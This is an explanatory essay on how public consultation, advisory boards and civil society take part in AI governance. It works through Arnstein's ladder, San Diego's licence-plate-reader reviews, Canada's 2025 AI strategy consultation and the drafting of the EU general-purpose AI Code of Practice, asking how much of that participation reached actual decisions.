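# Participatory audits, public red-teaming and civil society consultation in AI governance: inclusion without decision power

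## What separates being consulted from deciding

Public participation in AI governance means that governments, standards bodies and AI companies involve outsiders in their work on AI. A ministry may publish a draft rule and collect comments. A company may invite members of the public to try to make its chatbot misbehave, which is called public red-teaming. In a participatory audit, researchers examine a system together with the people it affects. The outsiders may be residents, academics or civil society organisations, which are non-profit bodies outside government and business, such as rights groups and consumer associations. A common argument for inviting them is that the people affected by an AI system are seldom the people who buy or run it.

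Decision power is the ability to approve, delay, change or stop a decision, whether or not the organiser agrees. Being invited to a consultation does not by itself give someone this power, even if they speak at length and everyone listens.

Under an ordinance that San Diego's city council approved in 2022, a Privacy Advisory Board reviews each surveillance technology before the council votes on it (Wray, *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*, 2022). The next year the police asked for streetlight cameras with automated licence plate readers, which pick number plates out of images and log where and when each car passed. The board members present on 22 June 2023 voted unanimously to advise against the purchase, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). Two members who had drafted an opinion in favour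 were absent. According to a draft of the board's memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the board objected because the police had not supplied critical information that the ordinance required. In August the council approved the plan anyway, by 7 votes to 2 for the cameras and 6 to 3 for the plate readers, as KPBS reported.

### One objection, five arrangements

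Suppose a city housing department wants to use software to rank applicants for public housing. A tenants' association objects because the software lowers the rank of anyone a landlord has ever taken to court, including tenants who won. What happens to the objection depends on how much power the association has over the decision.

Under plain consultation, the department asks for views but makes the decision itself. The association writes a letter, which may well persuade the department, perhaps because nobody there knew that the court records included cases the tenants had won. But if the department reads the letter and disagrees, it buys the software, and the association can do nothing more within the process.

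Advice usually comes from an advisory body, a standing group whose opinions the decision-maker is free to ignore. Here the association holds a seat, persuades the other members, and turns its complaint into a formal recommendation. The decision-maker can still lawfully ignore the recommendation, though doing so is more embarrassing than ignoring a letter.

Required consultation means that the law makes asking a condition of a valid decision. If the department skips the hearing, the association can ask a court to set the purchase aside, and it may gain months that way. If the department holds the hearing, listens politely and signs the contract the next morning, the purchase stands. (Some laws also oblige the organiser to answer objections with reasons, which is more work for the organiser but still leaves it free to say no.)

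Under co-decision, either the department needs the tenants' agreement to buy, or the tenants have votes on the body that decides. This gives the department a reason to bargain, and it might drop the court records in return for the tenants' support on everything else. The number of votes matters a lot. Two tenants on a board of eleven lose whenever the other nine vote together, and then they have little more power than advisers.

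A veto lets the tenants' association stop the purchase without anyone else's agreement. The tenants can block the ranking software but cannot make the department build something better. Still, a department that knows about the veto will probably call the association before it drafts the contract.

Real institutions mix these. San Diego's ordinance makes the board's review a required step, and what comes out of the step is advice.

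### Arnstein's ladder

The standard way to classify such arrangements is the eight-rung ladder in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). The higher the rung, the more power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and she based the ladder on what she had seen there and in the anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes.

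| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to engineer their support | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants' own attitudes as the thing to cure | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell people about a plan, often late and with no channel back | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | Tokenism |
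| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, or hold a few seats, and officials judge the advice | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate and make trade-offs with officials | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats where decisions fall | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Citizen power |

Although Arnstein called the middle rungs "tokenism", she thought that informing and consulting people could be legitimate steps towards full participation. She objected to officials who offer nothing else. On rungs three to five, people may speak and officials may listen, but the people cannot make the officials act on what they hear.

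Her own examples include a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions. So consultation can change a plan, sometimes simply because the officials had their facts wrong. But it worked in Denver because the planners were willing to be persuaded, and the education programme would have gone ahead if they hadn't been.

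In New Haven, by contrast, an official told 300 residents at a mostly hostile meeting that the meeting was itself an example of participation in planning, then took a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. Arnstein was scathing about organisers who measure participation by how many people come to meetings, take brochures home or answer a questionnaire. Her ladder ranks participation by how much power people have, so a well-attended meeting can still rank low. *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (Axios, 2025) reports that the city council heard more than 100 speakers in December 2025 before it voted to let the police keep the plate readers. Despite the turnout, the hearing reached only rung four of the ladder, consultation.

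Arnstein listed the ladder's faults herself. Real programmes might need 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries, neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and the ladder omits the obstacles that keep people from gaining power, such as racism and paternalism among the powerful and weak organisation and distrust among the powerless. A high rung does not guarantee a good decision, and whether participants ought to hold power at all is a separate question. Legally required consultation has no rung of its own, and arguably should not have one, since a duty to consult people does not give them more power.

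### Four questions for any mechanism

Judging which rung of the participation ladder a process belongs on requires facts about that process. Four questions cover most of them: who may take part; when they take part relative to the decision; what time, money and information they have; and what happens if they object.

San Diego's 2023 process did fairly well on the first two points. A standing board reviewed the proposal and residents could speak before the city signed a contract that September. The process did worse on information, if the board was right that the police had withheld information the ordinance required. Objections did not bind the city.

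Participants may need their own technical help to influence a decision. Arnstein described a meeting in Providence where elected residents, nearly all of whom were attending three to five meetings a week, considered a plan for six small playgrounds. Half the neighbourhood was black, but the plan put four of the six playgrounds in the white half. When black representatives pointed this out, the official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot and available land. Observers from a federal agency could see that fairer options existed within the budget. The residents could not see this and endorsed the plan. They had raised the right objection in time, but had no one on their side who could check the official's arithmetic.

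Information also shapes what people think to ask for. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein suggested that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the women had known that free health insurance might be an option.

### Participation-washing

Organisers have reasons to make a process look more open than it is. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned their field against "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, but did not formally define the term. A workable definition is presenting a process as participatory when participants could not influence its outcome.

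Sloane and colleagues distinguished three kinds of participation. Participation as work is the labour that makes AI systems function, such as labelling images or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Much of this work is unpaid, and people often don't know they are doing it. Participation as consultation is a short project, such as a workshop or design sprint, after which the designers return to their own work. Participation as justice means long partnerships built on mutual benefit. Sloane and colleagues doubted that companies could manage this, because firms make money by spreading one product across many settings, while a partnership is specific to one. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares these categories with Arnstein's ladder, and they match fairly well, though the ladder has no place for people who take part without knowing it.

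The charge of participation-washing is as much about how a company labels its process as about how much power participants have. A company that says "we will read your comments and then do what we think best" has consulted people honestly. If it runs the same process but claims that communities are shaping its technology, it is participation-washing. The test is whether participants *could* have changed the outcome. Their failure to change it is weaker evidence, because they may have had a fair chance and lost.

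### How much participatory AI is consultation

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, tried to measure how much power participants get in AI projects that call themselves participatory. They searched computing and AI conference papers for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design", and kept the 80 that described actual design work on an AI system. Two team members coded each paper on why the project involved people, what was open to discussion, who took part and in what form. The scale had four modes, in which participants were asked for preferences (consult), deliberated over options set by others (include), helped create the options (collaborate), or shaped the procedure and decided the outcome (own). The team also interviewed 12 researchers whose papers were in the set.

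Most of the projects were closer to consulting participants than to letting them decide. All 80 let participants influence the user interface. Only 8 involved them in settling the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 took their input on the model itself, such as which features it used or where to set the cutoff between a yes and a no. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences through surveys, interviews and similar methods, 57 consulted people only once. Three kept community members involved from start to finish.

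None of the 80 allowed participants to rule out AI as the solution. That is the figure people will want to quote, and it is partly an artefact. Delgado and colleagues point out that these were AI projects by definition, and a group that talked its researchers out of building anything would hardly have produced a paper for the set. The 8 in 80 on scope is the sturdier number. (Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, cites the survey for the claim that participation without power is not democratic, but gives this figure as ten.)

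The sample is also limited to published research up to 2023, so it provides little direct evidence about government hearings or commercial products. But the teams chose to advertise their work as participatory, so one would expect them to do better than average.

The interviews suggest that many researchers wanted to go further but ran out of time, money or management support. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one of them told the team, adding that two hours was better than nothing. That may be true, and Delgado and colleagues do not think every project should hand ownership to its participants. But participants who get two hours with the interface, after someone else has decided what the system is for, have much less say than the word "participatory" implies.

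### Influence and coincidence

Participants without decision power may still influence a decision. A comment, objection or test result has influence if the decision would have been different without it. That difference can be a delay or a change of wording that alters what someone must do. An acknowledgement in the foreword or a line in a summary of responses is not influence.

Nobody observes the decision that would have been made without consultation, so people look for matches between requests and outcomes. If the association asked for X and the final policy contains X, they conclude that the association won X. In the housing software example, if the department drops the court records three months after the tenants' letter, the letter may seem to be the cause. But the department's lawyers may have warned it about the same thing, or the vendor may have been removing that feature for all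 its customers. The tenants may also have heard that the change was coming and asked for it because it looked winnable. In each case, the policy would match the request even though the letter had no effect. Better evidence would be a draft from before the letter that lacks the change, an unusual detail in the policy that only the tenants had proposed, or internal papers that give the letter as the reason.

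San Diego shows that the line between being consulted and deciding can be hard to draw. In *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025), the Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop using licence plate readers until the police had made a long list of changes. A council committee voted unanimously to disregard that advice, 10News reported, and in December the full council voted 5 to 3 to keep the readers. On 16 November 2026 the council voted unanimously to end the programme, which was roughly what the board had asked for, a year late.

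NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR cameras* (2026) suggests that the vote was mostly due to causes other than the board. Two council members changed sides after learning that police had used the license plate readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. Other causes had been building for longer. In *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, council leaders LaCava and Lee (2025) had already written that a shift at the federal level was making residents worry about surveillance data. A third council member had withdrawn his support in October 2026, before the tracking story, after months of vocal opposition from residents.

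The 2025 vote is the nearest thing to a control. The board had objected and the chamber was packed, but the tracking story had not yet broken, and the council kept the cameras. This suggests that the board's advice was not enough by itself. It is harder to say whether the advice was necessary. The council reconsidered the cameras only because the ordinance requires a yearly review, and the board's criticisms may have given opponents some of their material.

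It can also be a mistake to infer from a lost vote that a board had no influence. In 2025 the police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, according to Axios, and the police chief told the council that his department had expanded its audits and tightened its rules on sharing data. "Accept or consider" doesn't show how many recommendations the police adopted, and the department was under pressure from several directions, so the board may not have caused these changes. But if even a few of those rules exist because the board asked for them, the board changed how the police used the cameras, even though it failed to get them switched off that year.

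## Public calls for comment on AI policy

In an open call for comment, a government publishes questions and anyone may answer before a closing date. This is an inexpensive way to consult a whole country, but the public supplies only the answers. Officials write the questions, set the deadline, summarise the responses and draft the policy, so they can weaken an objection at several stages without refusing to hear it.

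Canada's "national sprint" on AI, which ran from 1 to 31 October 2025, is a good case for tracing these steps because the government published so much of its material. Canada had no AI law at the time. The previous government's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had died with the parliamentary session in January, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, wanted a national strategy soon.

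### The questions, the experts and the deadline

Solomon's ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked 26 questions under eight headings, reprinted in its *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Seven were about commercialising AI and building up Canadian companies, including one on what supports would make Canada's champions "own the podium". Three were about safety and public trust. The digital rights group OpenMedia complained in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the government had asked almost nothing about harms. This slightly overstates the problem, since questions under other headings touched on bias and security risks. The framing of the questions deserves more criticism than the number about harms. For example, "Where is the greatest potential for impactful AI adoption in Canada?" leaves no obvious place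 for someone who thinks a welfare office shouldn't adopt AI at all.

Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 experts to consult their networks and write recommendations. About half the members listed in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* came from companies, investment firms or business groups. The others included professors, a union researcher and the head of a First Nations technology council, but nobody from a human rights or civil liberties organisation. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government hurriedly added a law student after Black scholars protested that the task force had no Black member.

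The experts were also supposed to report within about a month. ISED did not publish their reports until early February, which Scassa took as a sign that the timetable had been unrealistic, but ISED gave the public no extension.

The government argued that it had to hurry because Canada had fallen behind. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney had asked Solomon to bring the strategy forward by two years. Only about 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) warned that slow adoption could drive talent and start-ups abroad.

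Critics wanted the deadline moved to 2 February 2026. The strategy came out on 4 June, seven months after the call closed. If every later step had still taken as long as it did, the extension would have delayed the strategy until September. That is a real drawback, but a modest one for a plan with targets running to 2034.

### Who answered

More than 11,300 people and organisations responded, which made this the largest public consultation in ISED's history. About 83 per cent answered as individuals. All respondents together gave about 64,600 answers, fewer than six each on average, and left more than three quarters of the possible answers blank.

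Businesspeople made up 19 per cent of respondents and academics 13 per cent. ISED counted civil society under "other", a category that made up almost 6 per cent of respondents and also included software developers, actors and librarians. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published breakdown how many rights groups or community associations took part.

Some of the percentages also cover fewer people than they seem to. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* mentions more than 11,000 Canadians, then lists sectors, with information technology first at 35 per cent. In the full report, that figure is a share of only the 1,860 respondents who named a sector, or about a sixth of all respondents. Of the 3,132 who gave their organisation's location, 7.6 per cent were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

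### What a machine summary can hide

Reading 64,600 answers is a lot of work, but less than it sounds. At one minute per answer, it would take one person working full time about 1,077 hours, or 29 weeks, and ten people about three weeks. Sorting the answers takes longer than reading them, especially if two people code each one and then settle their disagreements. But ISED published its summary on 2 February 2026, thirteen weeks after the call closed. In that time, ten full-time readers could have spent about four and a half minutes on each answer.

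ISED instead used four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the submissions into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages, and outside researchers advised on the method, including how to find minority opinions. Some of the models' text went straight into the published report. ISED defended the approach as thorough, unbiased and "months faster than traditional methods".

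It also reported that the system sorted at least 90 per cent of responses correctly, which means it may have missorted up to 6,460 answers. Random errors would hardly change the overall picture, but errors concentrated in sarcastic, mixed or unusual answers would be worse, because an open call is best placed to turn up such comments. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost objected that ISED had not disclosed its prompts or how its reviewers checked the output, and that respondents could not opt out of machine processing. Attard-Frost accepted that automation has a place in consultations this large.

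The bigger problem was the lack of counts. According to the summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent, and "many" warned of an AI bubble. A reader cannot tell whether "many" means 300 people or 6,000, or whether they were mostly companies or private citizens. If most individuals wanted strict rules and most businesses wanted lighter ones, a statement that respondents favoured a balanced approach would describe the views of hardly any of them.

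"Strongly emphasized" is a claim about quantity, and nobody can check it without a number. There is still a decent argument for leaving numbers out. The respondents had volunteered, so percentages would not measure what Canadians think, and newspapers would have reported them as if they did. In BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, says such reports are meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion.

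BetaKit, a technology news site, counted keywords in the raw responses. Language about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and language about its harms in 34.6 per cent. Environmental harm appeared in 27 per cent and productivity in 21 per cent, although ISED had made adoption and productivity its second theme. The most common word group was "ethics", "ethical" and "ethically". These are counts of mentions, so a respondent who wrote that ethical rules would discourage investment counts under both headings. Still, they give a rough sense of proportion that the official summary lacked. The minister's office did not answer BetaKit's question about how the ministry had weighted the responses.

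Scassa compared how the body and conclusion of the summary treat regulation. She found repeated calls in the body for "meaningful regulation" and, for generative AI, for strict rules with penalties. The conclusion instead emphasizes "regulatory clarity", streamlined frameworks and a "general consensus" around certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy, which seemed to her rather convenient for a government already heading that way. The conclusion clearly moves away from binding rules, but she slightly overstated the shift, because it keeps a call for strict liability laws under security.

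Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found in *An Illusion of Consensus* that ISED had similarly understated disagreement among the experts. He ran the 32 task force reports through two language models and compared the results with the official summary. He did not test how ISED had handled the public's answers. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. ISED's summary presented trust as a goal they all shared. Geist was comparing one machine summary with another, which is a weak test by itself. But BetaKit's reporters read all the reports and also found the experts divided, describing a "fractured but urgent road map" in *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*.

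All this criticism was possible because ISED published the raw answers and expert reports at the same time as its summary. Most consultations give outsiders much less to check, and Scassa thought ISED's approach should become normal practice.

### The boycott and the People's Consultation

More than 160 organisations and experts refused to take part. In their open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), they asked for the February deadline, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. They accused the government of seeking "public legitimacy for an outcome already decided from behind closed doors". They cited as evidence Solomon's earlier announcement that he would move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm.

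Boycotting an open call is risky because the call can go ahead without the boycotters, whereas a party that walks out of a negotiation may prevent a deal. Here the call went ahead, and ISED did not mention the controversy in its summary. Some signatories of the letter responded to the call anyway, including OpenMedia, which repeated its complaints in its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*.

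On 21 January 2026 the critics opened their own call, the People's Consultation on AI. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) was one of the organisers. According to its *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026), the organisers welcomed anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to a full expert analysis, and asked whether AI should be adopted as well as how. People had two months to respond, with guides for different levels of knowledge and materials for running a discussion in their own community.

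The People's Consultation on AI drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Twelve came from "micro-consultations", or local group discussions, so more than 65 people took part, but the total was still far below 11,300. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory human rights assessments of public-sector AI and for openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. The AI Ethical Futures Lab passed on a proposal to tax corporations that profit from AI. A Vancouver parents' group objected that people talk about AI as if it were inevitable.

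On 30 March Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, sent the submissions to the prime minister and two ministers on the organisers' behalf. She asked them to acknowledge receipt "if possible". The People's Consultation gave participants more time and help than the sprint had, but no more power, because the same ministers would still decide.

### What reached the Canadian strategy

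In his foreword to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), Solomon wrote of the people the government had consulted that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". He credited the 11,000 submissions and the task force but did not name the People's Consultation.

The government promised some of what the sprint's respondents wanted, including a stronger privacy law, an online safety law, free AI training for everyone, C$50 million for its AI Safety Institute and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. It did not promise the strict regulation of generative AI that many respondents had demanded. Geist (2026) noted in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation and that the certification would be voluntary. He thought dropping an EU-style law was defensible but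 saw a disconnect between what the government had heard and what it reported hearing.

CIPPIC, a technology law clinic that had responded to the sprint, compared the strategy with 31 recommendations from a brief it had sent to Parliament. *CIPPIC's Initial Analysis of Canada's AI Strategy* marks 16 as present. The strategy included seven of the nine recommendations on innovation, education and the workforce. It included three of the nine on how to legislate, with nothing on civil liability for harm, and none of the three on intellectual property. This pattern fits the questions ISED had asked, but it also fits what Solomon had wanted before asking them, so the seven matches are weak evidence that the clinic persuaded anyone.

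The People's Consultation fared worse on its main demands. The government promised high standards for its own use of AI, but CIPPIC found no regulations to support the promise. The Muslim lawyers had wanted openness about AI in policing and national security, but the strategy commits Canada to speeding up AI deployment with police and intelligence agencies, for purposes such as fraud prevention and cyber defence.

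The online safety law, which is to cover chatbots, is weak evidence that the consultation influenced policy. Several submissions had raised the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after which it emerged that OpenAI had shut down the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police. But Solomon had summoned OpenAI over the case himself, so he probably didn't need the submissions to alert him to it.

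Reactions to the strategy differed roughly according to what people had asked for. A director at the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which had responded to the sprint, praised the strategy's "good direction" in National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy*. NUPGE, a union federation, objected in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) that the strategy lacked strong legislation. Khoo, quoted in Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), called the strategy "a few notches above a coercive vision board".

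### Two calls of similar size

The UK government ran a consultation on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025 and received about 11,500 responses. It set out four options and said it preferred to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. In a progress statement in December 2025, the government told Parliament that 88 per cent of those who answered through the online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent backed its preferred option. In March 2026 ministers reported that they no longer had a preferred option.

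The government changed course after a large response, but the commenters had help. Musicians released a silent album in protest, and newspapers campaigned on their front pages. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords used a power the commenters lacked, delaying a data bill by repeatedly amending it to protect copyright owners until the government accepted a legal duty to report on the question. The government withdrew the rule the commenters disliked but did not adopt the one that 88 per cent of them wanted.

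In February 2025, the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments in about five weeks. President Trump had already ordered officials to write a plan that would sustain American dominance in AI. Many individuals opposed training AI on copyrighted work without permission, while OpenAI and Google asked for the freedom to do it. The plan, published that July, made no recommendation on copyright. It proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, which was close to OpenAI's request for relief from state laws. The administration favoured deregulation anyway, so the similarity does not show that OpenAI's comment had any effect.

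The three calls drew similar numbers of responses, so volume can't explain why only the British government backed down. A better explanation may be that Britain had made a specific proposal, which people could object to in large numbers and ministers could withdraw. Canada and the United States asked open questions before any draft existed. Consulting this early is meant to give the public more influence, and sometimes does, but it also leaves people without a specific proposal to block.

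### Whether comments change rules

The best evidence comes from American rulemaking, where commenters have stronger legal protections than in any of these three cases. A US agency that writes a binding regulation must usually publish a draft, take comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court may strike down the rule if it fails to. Because the draft is public, researchers can compare it with the final text.

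In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee compared public comments with the changes agencies made to 40 rules. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters had asked for, especially where business supplied a larger share of the comments. Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) covered 11 rules. She found that businesses dominated the comments at two of her three agencies, but she saw no clear favouritism towards them, and most of the changes were minor. In both studies, a match between comments and rule changes may be coincidental, because a company with good lawyers may comment mainly where it expects to win.

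The detail of comments seems to matter more than their number. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla et al., 2020) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns at the US Environmental Protection Agency and found the agency less responsive to them than to detailed technical comments. This is partly justified, since copies of a letter add no new facts. However, it disadvantages people who know that a system harms them but can't draft an amendment.

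Comments from non-profits are not always independent of business. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), matched corporate donations to comments on federal rules. After a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely. An official who treated the two comments as independent would overestimate support for the company's view outside the industry.

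## Drafting the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union gave participants three successive drafts to object to when it drew up its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, whereas Canada asked its public for ideas before anyone had written a strategy. Outsiders can compare the EU drafts to see which objections the drafters accepted.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can be used for many tasks. The EU's AI Act has special rules for the companies that provide them, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the risks of large-scale damage arising from the models' most advanced capabilities. The Act does not specify exactly which risks to look for or how to test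 for them. The Code fills in these details, so the people who drafted it settled much of what the law would mean in practice.

### What signing does, and who decided

Companies may choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the AI Act either way. Signing gives them a ready-made way to show the regulator that they comply, while companies that don't sign must find another. The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) calls this a "presumption of compliance". The regulator can still find that a signatory has broken the law, since the preamble to the second draft warned that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

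The Commission's AI Office ran the process and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests at stake, and for a mix of genders and countries. The chairs led four working groups and wrote the text.

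Nearly 1,000 participants commented on the draft Code, including AI companies, other businesses, copyright holders, academics and civil society organisations. They had no vote on the wording, which the chairs controlled. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, were to assess the finished Code. The Commission and the Board approved it in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The participants were therefore on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

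| Date | Step | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office invites organisations to take part and opens a first consultation | Until September; 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting, held online | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 14 days, until 28 November; 354 submissions |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 27 days, until 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 19 days, until 30 March |
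| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the final Code, which the drafters missed | |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | No further round |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* web page offered participants two weeks for written comments on each draft. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) closed at noon on the fourteenth day. The later windows were longer, although the 27 days for the second draft included Christmas and New Year. Participants also had trouble planning their work. The Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) gave the week of 17 February as the likely date of the third draft, which appeared about three weeks later.

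The number of comments fell with each draft. The first draft received 354 submissions, while the Commission holds about 229 general feedback forms on the second and 158 on the third. Some of the fall may only reflect a change of format, because later rounds also had separate forms for individual working groups.

The chairs were short of time too. They published the second draft three weeks after comments on the first had closed, so they had to review about 17 submissions a day while rewriting the text. In their opening statement, they warned that if a passage had not changed, they might not have dealt with it yet.

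The May deadline set by the AI Act is a fair excuse for the short comment windows before it, but the drafters missed that deadline by more than nine weeks. The three comment windows totalled 60 days. The drafters then took 102 days after the last one closed to release the final text, and did not publish another draft for comment in that time.

### Who could talk to the chairs

Shortly before the May deadline, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting. They interviewed insiders and read confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they were not neutral. They did not state how many people they had interviewed, and several of their sources were anonymous. The people they quoted about the meetings came from think tanks, civil society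 and writers' groups, and none came from an AI company. Still, the Commission's own documents confirm a good part of what they found.

The investigation's main finding was that companies developing large models had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which the other participants could not attend. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. The Commission had promised to share the minutes with all participants but, according to the investigation's sources, had not done so.

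Everyone else relied on working group meetings and large plenary sessions, all online. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, a polling tool, and could vote for other people's questions. The AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, though they could react with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but sometimes had to do so before seeing the document under discussion.

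Voting was an open way to choose questions in a meeting of hundreds of people, but it favours questions that many participants share. For example, a question about how a model treats deaf users might interest only three of 400 organisations and never reach the top ten, however serious the problem. Its supporters would need to find allies before the meeting. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council tried to do this, but the AI Office had not given her a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards.

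Civil society organisations eventually got only one workshop of their own, on 24 March 2025, six days before the last comments were due. Model providers had their first workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, and their fourth was scheduled for the same week as the civil society workshop. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, recalled that at the civil society workshop "they told us there would only be minor changes possible".

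The consumer federation BEUC was much happier with the chairs. Its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) praised their openness and thanked them for the March workshop. But BEUC also acknowledged that there was little scope for substantial changes by then, and it limited its comments to two topics. Because BEUC had no complaint about the chairs' conduct, its acknowledgement is better evidence of how little could still change than another complaint would be.

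### The organisers' and companies' replies

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied the charge of favouritism, telling Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that nobody had received special treatment and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's explanation on its web page that model providers would have dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary sessions because they were the Code's "main addressees".

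That explanation is a better defence than the denial. The companies would have to carry out the tests, and they know things about training and evaluating large models that few outsiders do. Rules they could not follow would not protect anyone. This is a good reason to ask companies what is feasible, but a weaker reason to ask them which risks matter. Civil society organisations had at least as much to contribute on that question, and the chairs could have met them separately before the first draft too.

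Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more charitable. He pointed out to the investigators that the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. He said one could see the arrangement as a compromise in which civil society joined the process and the companies got direct access to the chairs.

Google thought the process was tilted against model developers, and complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" them. Google was right about the numbers. If 15 companies were nearly half of the providers invited to the workshops, there were a little over 30 providers among nearly 400 organisations, or about 8 per cent. Participants did not vote on the text, however, so numbers mattered mainly for choosing questions in the big meetings. Providers could lose to everyone else there, but they had another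 way to put their questions.

### What happened to the discrimination risk

The drafters had to list the systemic risks that every provider of an advanced model must examine, and this main list changed between drafts. Under the second draft, a company had to define severity levels for each listed risk, including a level it would treat as unacceptable. It then had to test its model, reduce the risk and report the results to the AI Office.

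The first draft counted discrimination as a systemic risk only if it was both "large-scale" and "illegal". The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT), a digital rights group, asked the chairs to drop both words. CDT (2024) argued that a "large-scale" test could lead companies to neglect small minorities, who most need protection from discrimination. It also argued that companies could not easily tell which discrimination was illegal, because nobody was yet sure how discrimination law applied to these models.

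The second draft kept both words. It also kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the main list, citing as an example models used in important automated decisions about large numbers of people. The chairs placed other threats to fundamental rights, such as surveillance, on a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration".

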